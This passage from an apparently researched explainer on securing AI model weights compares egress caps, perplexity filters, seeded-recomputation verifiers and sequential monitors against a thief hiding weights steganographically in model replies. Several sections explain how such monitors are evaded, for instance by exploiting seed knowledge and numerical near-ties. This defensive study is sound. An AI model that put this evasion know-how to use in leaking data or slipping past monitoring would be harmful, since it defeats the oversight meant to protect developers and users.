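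These results leave out a practical problem for the thief. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sender and receiver usually need the same language model. Someone stealing a secret model doesn't yet have it on the outside. The compromised server could write its replies with a public model instead, but they might then differ noticeably from the real service's. This obstacle may not last, because the survey describes a shift towards schemes in which the two ends have unequal access. It also lists numerical differences between machines, which would corrupt some hidden data, as an unsolved engineering problem.

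### Filter or compress?

The critic's second objection was that the filter is "strictly worse" than compression. Text predictable enough to pass the filter is also compressible, so the developer could compress it and cap the smaller total. The critic gave two advantages of compression.

A limit on bits is easier to enforce securely than a filter that checks whether text looks normal. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* says the limit should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or just be the width of a wire, while the filter needs a language model.

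Compression can also go further, because with a shared seed the link may not have to carry the model's random choices. A filter that scores finished text has to allow for those choices.

A short calculation supports the critic. Suppose the filter passes any text averaging at most 4 bits of surprise per token. Every passing text of *N* tokens then has a probability of at least 2⁻⁴ᴺ under the small model. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so there are at most 2⁴ᴺ such texts, and choosing one conveys at most 4 bits per token. A threshold therefore sets a hard limit, but usually a loose one. To pass technical chat, a filter using plain Mistral-7B has to allow a little over 4 bits per token, more than a quarter of what random tokens could carry. Because the filter judges each message separately, a thief can use the full allowance in every message. A cap on the compressed total needs to allow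 only the average across all topics, which was 18% with the same model.

Karvonen made three points in reply.

- **The filter reduces how much data each word can hide.** This is true, and large compared with sending gibberish. Karvonen mentioned colleagues who had hidden data in text from GPT-2 small and found a major trade-off between natural wording and density, but had no figures. It doesn't answer the critic, though, since compression with a cap gives the same reduction or a bigger one. Karvonen also suggested that keeping the small model secret, or retraining it often, would make evasion harder. That should help against a thief whose text is slightly off. A thief who reproduces the normal probabilities exactly doesn't need to know anything about the filter.

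- **The filter can run before compression.** The order matters because well-compressed data looks random, and a filter placed after compression would flag all of it. But the machine that filters has to be one the attacker doesn't control. In the two-site design that Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed, the inner data centre compresses the replies, so a compromised server there could skip the check. It would be safer to score replies in the outer data centre, after decompression and before they go to users.

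- **The filter works best when the attacker holds only some machines.** This is the strongest reply. A thief with a few servers could send weights slowly inside the spare capacity of a cap, and the cap would give no sign of it. A filter can show that one server's replies have become strange while its neighbours' have not.

The critic is right about guarantees, and a developer who could adopt only one of the two measures should compress and cap. But the measures overlap. The number of compressed bits per token is the logarithm of the perplexity, so a site that already compresses its replies gets the score with almost no extra work. It could record that score for every server and customer, and keep the cap to limit a thief whose text looks normal.

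Neither view fully handles pictures and sound, which contain far more data than text and can't be usefully scored by a language model. Karvonen suggests having weak models compress and decompress them, which might both reduce the amount of data and filter it. The post gives no estimate of how well this would work.

### Pattern matching

An even simpler check looks for suspicious text, such as long runs of digits or blocks of encoded characters. It needs only regular expressions, which are short rules describing patterns of characters, and a few rules of thumb. Rinberg and colleagues call this syntactic filtering and consider it trivial to deploy but easy to evade, because a thief can write the same data as words.

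A perplexity filter should catch the crude version of that trick, since randomly chosen words don't form probable sentences. Rinberg and colleagues accept that it can detect text that looks normal on the surface but is statistically implausible. They still expect a capable attacker to get past it by making only word changes that keep the overall perplexity low. They conclude that both checks are a cheap first defence that leaves a substantial gap. Karvonen proposed the filter in 2024 and by the end of 2025 had co-written this more modest assessment.

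The assessment rests on argument, without a test of either filter. It seems sound to me within that limit, because the hiding schemes above are the kind of attack it describes.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a test of a perplexity filter against encoded model weights in either year. The closest experiments are on hidden messages in general.

In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, Shportko (2026) built 300 short passages from sentences of the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each sentence to suggest one of eight colours without naming it, for example by adding "bloodshed" for red, so each sentence carried 3 bits. A second model recovered the right colour 95.7% of the time. Shportko then scored the passages with Binoculars, a tool for spotting machine-written text. It divides a text's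 log-perplexity by a baseline calculated from two related models.

The passages with hidden colours scored 1.65 on average, compared with 1.34 after another model had paraphrased them. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small relative to the spread of scores within each group (standard deviations of 1.23 and 0.73). Only 63.3% of the passages scored lower once paraphrased, so an alarm based on this score would make many mistakes on individual messages. The comparison was also imperfect, because the paraphrased passages still revealed the right colour 54.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

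Shportko also offers a proof that hiding a message in a text while keeping its meaning must make the text more complex. This does not guarantee that a good enough filter can always succeed, because the proof assumes that someone could reconstruct the original text from the rewritten one, which need not be true. A filter at a network exit also has no original to compare with, because a compromised server writes its reply from scratch.

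*Anchored Sliding Window* (2026) presents a method that hides about one bit per token in text whose perplexity differed by only 0.2 from that of ordinary text, which averaged 15.1. No practical perplexity threshold could separate the two. Yet a detector trained on examples was right 74.5% of the time, so the text had other traces that average perplexity did not capture. An error rate of one in four is far too high for judging single replies at a large service, but weak evidence adds up when a security team combines thousands of replies from the same machine.

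Better detectors may be possible. Yan and colleagues reviewed 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods, and found that detection using large language models had received little attention. The five detectors that researchers most often use to test new hiding methods date from 2019 and 2020. A filter built on a current model could well catch more of the imperfect hiding methods, but it could not detect data hidden in text whose probabilities the attacker had left unchanged.

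## Third view: recompute a sample of replies on a trusted machine

A perplexity filter checks only the text, so it misses a thief who keeps the text statistically normal. The developer also has the seed, and can use it to work out which word an honest server would have sent. In the earlier example of "big" and "large", a server that uses stolen bits to choose the word will send a different word from an honest one about half the time.

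Rinberg and colleagues built a defence on this in their November 2025 paper on verifying inference. A separate trusted machine, the verifier, recomputes a random sample of replies from their logged seeds and compares the results with what the site sent.

### Log, replay, compare

The system works in three steps:

1. The machine that passes messages between users and the inference server logs every prompt, reply and seed, along with the exact versions of the model and the code.
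2. The verifier, which has its own trusted copy of the model and code, picks logged replies at random and recomputes them.
3. If the differences exceed a set threshold, the security team investigates.

The logging has to happen outside the inference server. Otherwise a thief could log the honest reply and send a different one.

The verifier runs the model once over the prompt and the reply together, which gives the next-token probabilities at every position. At each position, it uses the seed to find the expected token, meaning the one an honest server would have picked, and compares it with the token in the reply. Each probability is based on the words the site actually sent, so an early mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons. It would if the verifier generated the reply again with the same seed. If the server wrote "the cat sat on" and the verifier wrote "the cat sat beside", everything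 afterwards could differ even though both machines were honest.

Like the perplexity filter, this check takes less compute than generating the reply and can run after the reply has gone out, but it has to use the full model. Rinberg and colleagues also mention a stricter arrangement in which every reply, not just a sample, must pass the check before it leaves, and the server regenerates any that fail.

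### How a seed picks a token

Many services run their models on vLLM, an open-source program that picks tokens by Gumbel-max sampling. The seed produces a pseudo-random number, called Gumbel noise, for every token in the vocabulary. At the standard randomness setting, the server adds this noise to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is distributed so that, over many seeds, the server picks each token at a rate equal to its probability.

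Here are two positions in a reply, with the same three candidates but different noise. All the numbers are invented.

| Token | Probability | Logarithm | Noise at A | Total at A | Noise at B | Total at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | 50% | −0.693 | 0.100 | −0.593 | 0.100 | −0.593 |
| large | 30% | −1.204 | 0.950 | **−0.254** | 0.610 | −0.594 |
| huge | 20% | −1.609 | −0.400 | −2.009 | −0.400 | −2.009 |

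At position A, "large" wins even though "big" is more probable. Anyone with the probabilities and the seed can repeat the addition and get the same answer. If a server sends "big" here, its token scores 0.339 below "large"; if it sends "huge", the gap is 1.755. At position B, "big" beats "large" by only 0.001.

Other programs, such as Ollama, draw one random number between 0 and 1 and pick the token whose share of that range contains it. Rinberg and colleagues provide a check for this method, but all their tests used Gumbel-max sampling.

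### Why honest machines disagree

Near-ties like the one at position B cause trouble because two honest machines rarely calculate exactly the same probabilities. Chips round their results as they go, so the order of addition matters. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101.

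An inference server does a vast number of such additions, in an order that depends partly on how many requests it is handling at once. Rinberg and colleagues call this variation in order the most common source of numerical noise. Different chips and software versions add more noise. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, a tiny numerical difference can also change which sub-networks the server uses.

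*MarginGate* (2026) explains that a difference in the last bit of a score can change the chosen token only if the top candidates have nearly equal scores. Such noise therefore rarely changes the text, and the mismatches it does cause occur mostly at these near-ties, which the verifier can identify.

Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. About 95% of the points in the resulting tree of replies had only one continuation, and nearly all the rest had two. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, where they controlled the load, 99.8% of the points had only one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper about checking whether a provider runs the model it advertises, found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly between server and verifier. When a token differed, there were usually only two or three candidates.

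### How much a thief can hide in the noise

A verifier that raised an alarm at every mismatch would constantly flag honest replies. If it ignored mismatches, a thief could use each one to send 16 or 17 bits, enough to specify any token in a vocabulary of 65,000 to 130,000.

The verifier therefore scores how plausible each mismatch is. Karvonen and colleagues use the shortfall from the table as the score. It is zero for the expected token, 0.001 for "large" at position B and 1.755 for "huge" at position A. Rinberg and colleagues convert the shortfall into the likelihood that rounding noise of an assumed size would have made that token win. The verifier accepts every token whose likelihood reaches a chosen threshold. It might accept only "large" at position A, but would accept both "big" and "large" at position B.

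The size of this accepted set limits how much the thief can send. If the verifier accepts *N* tokens at a position, the thief's choice among them conveys at most log₂ *N* bits to an accomplice outside. That is nothing for one token and at most 1 bit for two. If the verifier accepts two tokens at 20 positions in a 1,000-token reply and one at the other 980, the thief can send at most 20 bits in that reply without being detected, compared with at least 16,000 if nobody checked.

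This holds for any way of hiding data, so the defender doesn't have to predict the thief's method. A looser threshold produces fewer false alarms but accepts more tokens, so it lets more data through.

### Three proved limits

Rinberg and colleagues prove three limits on a thief who avoids being flagged. They differ mainly in what the thief and the accomplice know.

The most general limit assumes that the defender and the thief both know the seed and the model's probabilities. If the defender accepts replies with at most *r* bits of surprise per token, given the seed, the thief can send at most *r* bits per token. The reasoning is the same as for the perplexity threshold in the previous section, but knowing the seed lets the defender set *r* far lower than a filter could. The researchers expect a capable thief could get close to this limit.

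The theorem also bounds the false-alarm rate, but that bound is below 100% only when *r* is so large that the limit on leakage is useless. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be measured in tests.

The other two limits apply when the accomplice doesn't know the seed. They make the simplifying assumption that each position has a small, independent chance of having more than one acceptable token. Based on their experiments, the researchers suggest a 2% chance of two acceptable tokens. Both limits also require the seed to have more bits than the reply can carry, so that the thief can't pass the seed on inside the reply.

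One of these two limits applies when the server must ask a trusted machine for fresh randomness at each token and receives it only after committing to the previous token. The thief then can't look ahead for useful near-ties. The researchers describe this limit as very strong, but their printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token for the 2% case, which would be very weak. The formula appears to assume that a forced token always differs from the one the thief wanted, although with two candidates it would match half the time by chance. Correcting for this gives about 0.0003 bits per token.

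The remaining limit holds even if the server can work out the randomness itself, as long as the randomness for each token depends on the tokens before it and the thief has time to try only a limited number of alternatives. A developer could restrict that time by requiring the server to produce tokens at a minimum speed. The thief can then send only slightly more than 0.02 bits per token, or about 20 bits in a thousand-token reply. The chance of exceeding this rate shrinks exponentially as the reply gets longer.

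The 2% figure is the weak point in both cases because it comes from ordinary prompts, and a thief whose accomplice is a customer can choose unusual ones. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts may produce more near-ties, or clusters of them, but leave the question open.

### What the developer has to trust

The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The verifier runs its code honestly. It can be slow and simple, and a separate team can run it on separate hardware, so it should be easier to protect than an inference server.
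- The logs are complete and nobody can alter them. Every outgoing message must also correspond to an incoming request.
- The thief can neither predict nor influence which replies the verifier will check. Otherwise the thief would hide data only in the others.
- Nobody tampers with the randomness.
- The thief has no side channels, such as the timing of messages.
- The verifier does not become another way out. It holds a copy of the weights, but it needs to send only its verdicts, so its own egress cap can be very low.

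The check assumes that a thief cannot control the random seed used to generate each reply. A thief who could choose the seed, or keep retrying until a convenient one came up, could hide information in that choice, and recomputation would miss it because every reply would still match its seed. The paper's main text allows an outside attacker to set the seeds, but an appendix rules this out. A developer should follow the appendix, which agrees with the paper's recommendation not to let users set seeds.

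The method also can't detect a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, since the copy on the trusted machine would produce the same text. The logs contain everything customers write. The provider already handles that text, but keeping it for verification creates another store of private data to protect.

The server could replace some of this trust by attaching a cryptographic proof that it had done the calculation correctly. Anyone could check the proof without the weights, but producing it is still far too slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that running and proving one inference on Llama-2-70B took 13.9 hours, even though the proof covered only five of the calculation's 163 chunks. Checking the proof took 46 seconds. Checking without the weights is useful to a customer who distrusts a provider, but a developer guarding its own model already has the weights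 and can recompute the reply.

### Tests on honest replies

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models. Two were Llama models from Meta, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two were mixture-of-experts Qwen models from Alibaba, the larger of which was Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, writing up to 500 tokens per answer. The researchers recomputed these honest replies and counted the tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position, but did not simulate a thief.

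The likelihood score turned out to be imperfect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it rated roughly 0.1% of honest tokens as maximally suspicious. The researchers therefore added another signal, the token's rank among the model's candidates before the noise. In their main results the verifier sorts tokens into three classes:

| Class | Likelihood | Rank | Most it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | At or above the threshold | Any | log₂ of the accepted set |
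| Suspicious | Below the threshold | Roughly the top 8 | 3 bits |
| Dangerous | Below the threshold | Lower | 16 or 17 bits |

With this rule, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the information capacity of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens, or about 0.08 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as a slowdown of at least 200 times. A thief using 1 terabyte of outgoing text a day to steal a 1-terabyte model would need more than 200 days instead of one. The results were slightly worse with longer prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

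The factor of 200 overstates what verification adds to simpler checks. Its baseline assumes a thief who uses every available bit, which would fill the replies with gibberish that even a perplexity filter would catch. By the estimate in the previous section, a thief who kept the text statistically normal could hide at most about 90 gigabytes in a terabyte of chatbot replies. Verification lowers that to 5 gigabytes, a reduction of about 18 times, which is still a large gain against the kind of thief that the filter misses.

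The paper gives the false-alarm rate for this result as 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the body. The body is probably right, because the graphs also measure false alarms in percent, and the abstract seems to be missing a percent sign.

Both figures are per token. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 0.01% would produce at least one in about 5% of 500-token replies, and a rate of 1% would produce at least one in more than 99%. Even at the lower rate, a large service would have too many alarms to investigate individually. Rinberg and colleagues leave each developer to decide how to combine token scores across replies, customers or machines.

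### What else recomputation catches

Karvonen and colleagues degraded Llama 3.1 8B by storing its weights at lower precision, then adjusted the randomness of its output until the average surprise matched that of the normal model. A detector based on average surprise, which is what the perplexity filter measures, did little better than guessing. The comparison with the seed still detected the change reliably.

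They also found that matching hardware matters for some models. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the verifier detected even small changes within a few thousand tokens when it used the same chips and software as the server. When they calibrated it to tolerate differences between two generations of Nvidia chips, it no longer reliably detected the smallest changes. Detection barely worsened for the two models that were not mixtures of experts.

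Another method in *DiFR* records a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. It can detect a coarsely stored model from two tokens, compared with about 300 for the seed comparison. But it doesn't check how the server picked its tokens. A server could write any text, run the model over that text and produce a correct fingerprint, so the method can't detect hidden messages by itself.

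These abilities give a developer a reason to build a verifier even if weight theft seems unlikely. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that prevented the service from picking the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Some users got Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. The comparison used to detect theft should also catch such faults. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings", which suggests practical use, but they give no details.

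Neither paper tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. It often makes generation 1.5 to 2.5 times faster. The verifier would have to reproduce the exact procedure, and some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would let a thief hide more data in the replies. Both papers outline ways to extend their methods to speculative decoding, but a developer that uses it can't assume that the published limits apply to its service.

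### Adding up weak evidence

A patient thief can make every mismatch look like rounding noise, so no single token reveals the theft. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combine evidence from many replies. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote both 2025 papers, so the main evidence for this approach comes from one connected group of researchers.

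Counting replies that contain a mismatch doesn't work well, because 41% to 87% of honest replies in tests had at least one. The gap between the two leading candidates is more informative. When they were almost equal, 10% to 40% of honest tokens mismatched, depending on the model. When the gap was widest, fewer than 0.1% did. The monitor therefore uses seven gap widths, starting from zero, and records for each one whether the reply contains a mismatch at a position with a wider gap.

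For each width, the researchers first measure how often honest replies trigger the event and take a cautious upper estimate, *q*. The monitor then starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it after every reply by

1 + λ × (*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The number λ is a bet that events will be more common than they should be. The monitor sets it from earlier replies only. It bets nothing unless events have been running above *q*, and it never bets more than 0.5/*q*.

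If *q* is 0.1, the largest allowed bet is 5. An event then multiplies the evidence by 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5, and a reply without one multiplies it by 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. An honest server triggers the event at most 10% of the time, so the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, and the evidence has no tendency to grow. A compromised server triggers it more often:

| Reply | Event? | Multiplier | Evidence |
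|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 5.5 | 30.3 |
| 3 | No | 0.5 | 15.1 |
| 4 | Yes | 5.5 | 83.2 |
| 5 | Yes | 5.5 | 457.5 |

The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 200, which happens at the fifth reply in this example. The real monitor adjusts its bet as it goes and averages the evidence from all seven widths, so if only one width shows any evidence, that evidence has to reach 1,400 to sound the alarm.

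The threshold of 200 comes from a 1939 theorem by Jean Ville. If a quantity starts at 1, never becomes negative and has no tendency to grow, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Adding another 0.5% for the risk that the honest rates were underestimated brings the chance of any false alarm to at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. An alarm that tested each token separately would eventually go off on honest traffic.

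### Attackers with and without the seed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated two attackers on four open models. Both knew the model, the prompt, the probabilities and the detector, but only one knew the seed. The researchers built 1,000 streams of 250 replies for each case by resampling replies to 250 test prompts.

The attacker without the seed couldn't tell which token the verifier would compute, so mismatches also appeared where rounding noise could not plausibly explain them. The monitor caught this attacker in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms on honest streams.

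The attacker with the seed knew where the near-ties were and deviated only there. The researchers tested three leak rates for each model:

| Model | Without the seed: median replies to alarm | With the seed, low rate: streams caught | With the seed, middle rate | With the seed, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
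| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this attacker escaped detection at every rate tested. That model and OLMoE are both mixture-of-experts models, and their honest tokens mismatched about three to four times as often as those of the other two models. This extra noise made the attacker harder to detect. The researchers point out that four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause.

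The result for the attacker with the seed probably applies to most existing systems. An ordinary inference server uses the seed to pick its tokens, so a thief who controls the server has it too. Keeping the seed secret requires a different design, such as one where a separate protected component makes the random choice. The tests give developers a strong reason to consider such a design, because the attacker escaped detection with the seed but was caught within about a dozen checked replies without it.

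Withholding the probabilities of the leading tokens would also help, because both simulated attackers relied on an accomplice who received them with each reply. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface does not return these probabilities, that OpenAI does not advertise them for GPT-5.6 and that Google is phasing them out for Gemini 3 models. Withholding them blocks the attacks as tested, but an accomplice who saw only the text could still receive data at a lower rate.

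### How the 2025 rule compared

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the three-class rule from 2025, set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. It did not detect the attacker without the seed in any stream, but it flagged every matching honest stream.

Both failures come from how the rule defines a dangerous token, which must be unlikely given the seed and also rank low among the model's candidates. This attacker always sent one of the model's top candidates, so the mismatches counted only as suspicious. Honest sampling occasionally picks a low-ranked token, and if rounding then makes the verifier compute a different one, the honest token counts as dangerous.

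The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed sounding an alarm at the first dangerous token. But it shows that their headline figure of 0.5% depends on suspicious tokens staying as rare as they are in honest traffic. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker without the seed produced no dangerous tokens and still sent an estimated 0.12 bits per token, more than the limit of about 0.08 that corresponds to the 0.5% figure. A developer therefore also has to watch for an excess of suspicious tokens, and the newer monitor offers a principled way to do something similar.

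### How far the newer results carry over

The monitor's guarantee against false alarms holds only while traffic resembles the honest replies used to calibrate it. A new product, a software update or a change in what customers ask could raise the rate of mismatches. The developer must also be sure that nobody compromised the server before or during calibration, or the thief's behaviour would become part of the baseline.

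The tests ran one request at a time, so they left out the variation in load that causes much of the noise on a busy server. A thief may therefore be harder to detect on a real service than in these tests.

A large developer could calibrate the monitor much better with more replies. The researchers estimated the honest rates from only 125 replies per model, so an event that never occurred during calibration still gets a cautious rate of about 5.6%. With 125,000 replies, that rate would be about 0.006%, and a few unexplained mismatches at wide gaps would stand out much more. This would help least against an attacker who knows the seed and copies the honest pattern closely.

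The rates that escaped detection are low, but at 0.03 bits per token, a terabyte of replies could still carry about 2 gigabytes of stolen data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that such a leak might be too slow to make stealing a whole model practical, but it would easily carry a password or another small secret.

### Removing the noise

A thief with the seed hides among honest mismatches, so a developer can also try to eliminate those mismatches. If the server and the verifier always produced the same tokens without tampering, the accepted set would contain one token at every position, and a single mismatch would show that something was wrong. The developer would still need the logs and the verifier.

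A trusted machine can reproduce a server's results exactly if their hardware and software match. In *EigenAI* (2026), two separate machines with Nvidia H100 chips and identical software produced exactly the same results in all 10,000 runs. Scores from an H100 and the older A100 differed by about one part in ten million, so a verifier that checks for exact matches needs the same type of chip as the server. This conflicts with the security case for building the verifier differently, because machines with the same hardware and software are likely to share flaws.

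Making output reproducible also slows the server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request that needed reproducible output slowed all the requests processed with it, cutting throughput by 56%. The paper's alternative keeps the fast calculation and checks each token against a reproducible one. *MarginGate* aims to reduce the slowdown further by intervening only when the leading candidate tokens have close scores. *Vosti* (2026) addresses a related problem, proving that the low-level programs give the same result regardless of how many requests the server handles together.

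Rinberg and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a measure that needs less computation. When the server finds several tokens nearly tied, it could pick one by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. That should remove many of the mismatches that honest servers produce, with little extra computation, although whether two tokens counted as tied would still sometimes depend on rounding.

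## Fourth view: secure the machines inside as well

Caps, filters and verifiers are designed for a site where intruders may already control the inference servers. Many security specialists think a developer should not accept that situation so readily. They want to make break-ins rare and keep the weights unreadable on any machine an intruder does break into. They would still guard the network exit, as one protection among several.

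### One exit against ten thousand machines

One argument for relying mainly on the exit is that it has a much simpler job than the servers inside. An inference server runs an operating system, drivers for its AI chips, networking software, the program that generates replies and management tools, which together contain many millions of lines of constantly changing code. A few engineers can read all the code in a device that only counts bytes, and auditors have one place to inspect. Because a site needs only a handful of these devices, the developer can also afford duplicates from different makers.

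The number of machines matters too. Suppose a site has 10,000 machines, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of breaking into any given one in a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them survive the year is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.0045%, so the chance of at least one break-in is about 99.995%. To bring that down to 0.1%, the same as for a single exit device with the original risk, the developer would have to make each machine about 10,000 times safer, with a yearly risk of one in ten million.

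The arithmetic is correct, but the machines are not independent. They usually run copies of the same software, so a flaw that opens one opens all of them. In the extreme case, the 0.1% is the chance that an attacker finds a flaw in the shared software that year:

| | Chance of at least one break-in | Machines lost when it happens | Average lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent machines | 99.995% | about 10 | 10 |
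| One shared flaw | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |

A real site lies somewhere between these rows. A stolen password or a badly configured server may expose only one machine, while a flaw in the operating system exposes nearly all of them. So the sum overstates how hard it is to defend the machines, since a developer who gets the shared software right protects the whole site at once. But it also understates how bad a failure can be, because an attacker who exploits a shared flaw gets every server, and any plan that depends on most servers staying secure then fails.

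Identical exit devices have the same problem, so duplicates need to come from different makers. The US National Security Agency has a "Rule of Two" for this purpose, and the SL5 Standard applies it to the links between buildings. Each link must have two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 James Anderson's planning study for the US Air Force proposed putting security into one small component. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but nobody could check all the software on such a machine. The component, called a reference monitor, would check every attempt by a program to use data. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The rest of the software could then be faulty or hostile without exposing the data.

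A network exit applies the same idea to a building. Its main strength is size, because a counter of outgoing data can be small. Whether data can bypass it depends on the site's physical security and on how many other network links the developer allows.

A counter at the exit also has less information to act on than Anderson's monitor, which runs inside a computer and can check which program is requesting which file and refuse the request. The counter only measures how many bits leave. It can't distinguish a reply to a customer from an encrypted piece of the weights, so it can limit the total but can't pick out a theft and block it.

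### Why location should confer no trust

Over the past two decades, companies have moved away from relying on a guarded boundary for security. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the weaknesses of such boundaries in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust" for the alternative. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by NIST, the US government's standards institute, is the standard account. Organisations that follow it assume an attacker is already on their network and give a machine no extra trust for being inside the building.

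Rose and colleagues compare the older approach to an airport. Passengers go through one security check, then mix freely in the departure area, where everyone is treated as trusted. The checkpoint can't control what they do after that. Likewise, an intruder who gets past a network's firewall can move from machine to machine with little to stop them. US agencies used to enforce fixed rules at a few large "choke points", partly because the technology of the time allowed little else. Some writers on weight theft use the same term approvingly for the network exit.

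Zero trust moves the checks closer to what needs protection. Each request for data or a service must come from a user and a device that have proved their identity, and access covers only one resource for one session. The system also checks the state of the device, such as whether its software is up to date, and encrypts traffic even between machines in the same room.

For model weights, this means that sharing a network with the inference servers would not be enough to let a billing server or a researcher's test machine read the weights file. That would protect against a large class of thefts in which an intruder breaks into an unimportant machine and moves from there towards a valuable one.

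Zero trust protects much less against a compromised inference server. That server needs permission to load the weights to run the model and to send data out to answer customers, so an attacker who controls it needs no further access. Zero trust therefore reduces the number of machines from which a theft can start, but stopping a theft from one of the remaining machines requires another defence.

The two approaches can also be combined. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to use a mixture of both, and note that most definitions of zero trust still describe it in terms of perimeters, only smaller ones. RAND calls for both. Its benchmarks use a four-stage scale of zero-trust maturity from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, rising from "Traditional" at SL1 to "Optimal" at SL4, where RAND also adds hardware limits on output.

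The strongest reason to secure the machines inside may be that a cap on bulk data leaving the data centre does not stop every attack. A rival state might steal research secrets small enough to fit under the cap, or sabotage a model or its training data, which requires no data to leave. Thiergart thinks the incentive for sabotage will grow if AI systems start doing much of the research that improves them, because even a short setback could then have permanent effects.

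### Attacks on firewalls and VPN devices

Advocates of inner security can also point out that attackers often get in through the devices on the network's boundary. These "edge devices" include firewalls and virtual private network (VPN) gateways, which let staff connect remotely through an encrypted link.

The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly analysis of data breaches. In the 2025 edition, edge devices and VPNs made up 22% of the targets when attackers exploited software flaws, up from 3% a year earlier, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The 2026 edition, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, gives a share of all breaches instead. Eclypsium (2026) reports that VPNs, firewalls, routers and switches figured in 5% of them, up from 1.5%. Eclypsium sells protection for such devices, so it has an interest in the trend, but it discloses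 that part of the rise comes from a change in how Verizon classifies remote access.

The share is still small, and the larger change is in attackers' use of flaws of every kind. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, which put flaws ahead of stolen passwords for the first time.

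Edge devices matter more for the attackers that AI developers worry about most. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Espionage groups targeted VPNs and routers, which usually can't run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers. One hidden program, BRICKSTORM, stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, so companies that kept logs for the usual 90 days could no longer find out how the intruders had got in.

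Google's review of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a fix exists, is consistent with this. Google Cloud reports that 48% of the zero-days it tracked in 2025 affected business technology, a new high. SecurityBrief Asia reports that 21 of these, about half, affected security and networking products. Of all the zero-days, 14 affected edge devices, which is probably an undercount because so few of these devices produce evidence.

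Pat Opet, head of information security at JPMorganChase, said in 2026 that half the critical flaws the bank had dealt with in the previous year were on perimeter devices. In a speech that Eclypsium quotes, Opet said the devices meant to be a company's front-line defence "are becoming our greatest weakness".

### Counting bytes is a different job

Defenders of the single exit can reasonably reply that these devices fail because they do work that a counter doesn't. A VPN gateway has to accept connections from anyone on the internet, interpret complicated login messages, store secrets and decide whom to let in. Each task needs code that a stranger can attack remotely. A meter on a split optical fibre, as in Greenblatt's design, has no network address, and nobody logs in to it.

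The breach figures also mostly measure how attackers get in, whereas the exit is meant to limit what gets out after they have broken in, for example through a hacked VPN gateway. Since almost every large company has firewalls and VPNs, those devices would appear in many breaches even if each one were fairly secure. None of the figures shows how often attackers defeat a simple counter. The reply is therefore plausible but has little practical evidence behind it, because few organisations have ever needed such a device.

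It also covers only the counter. The network exit of a public service also includes routers, and probably equipment that encrypts replies, filters them or keeps the logs a verifier needs. These are much more like the products that attackers keep breaking into than the counter is. Kutscher describes intruders using the built-in recording functions of edge devices to collect passwords and other sensitive data passing through them. At an AI company, a similar break-in where replies are still unencrypted would expose customers' conversations, even if the cap kept the weights safe.

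A developer should therefore keep the counter and the switch that cuts the link separate from everything else at the exit. If it enforces its cap as a setting on an ordinary commercial firewall, it gets little of the protection claimed for the cap.

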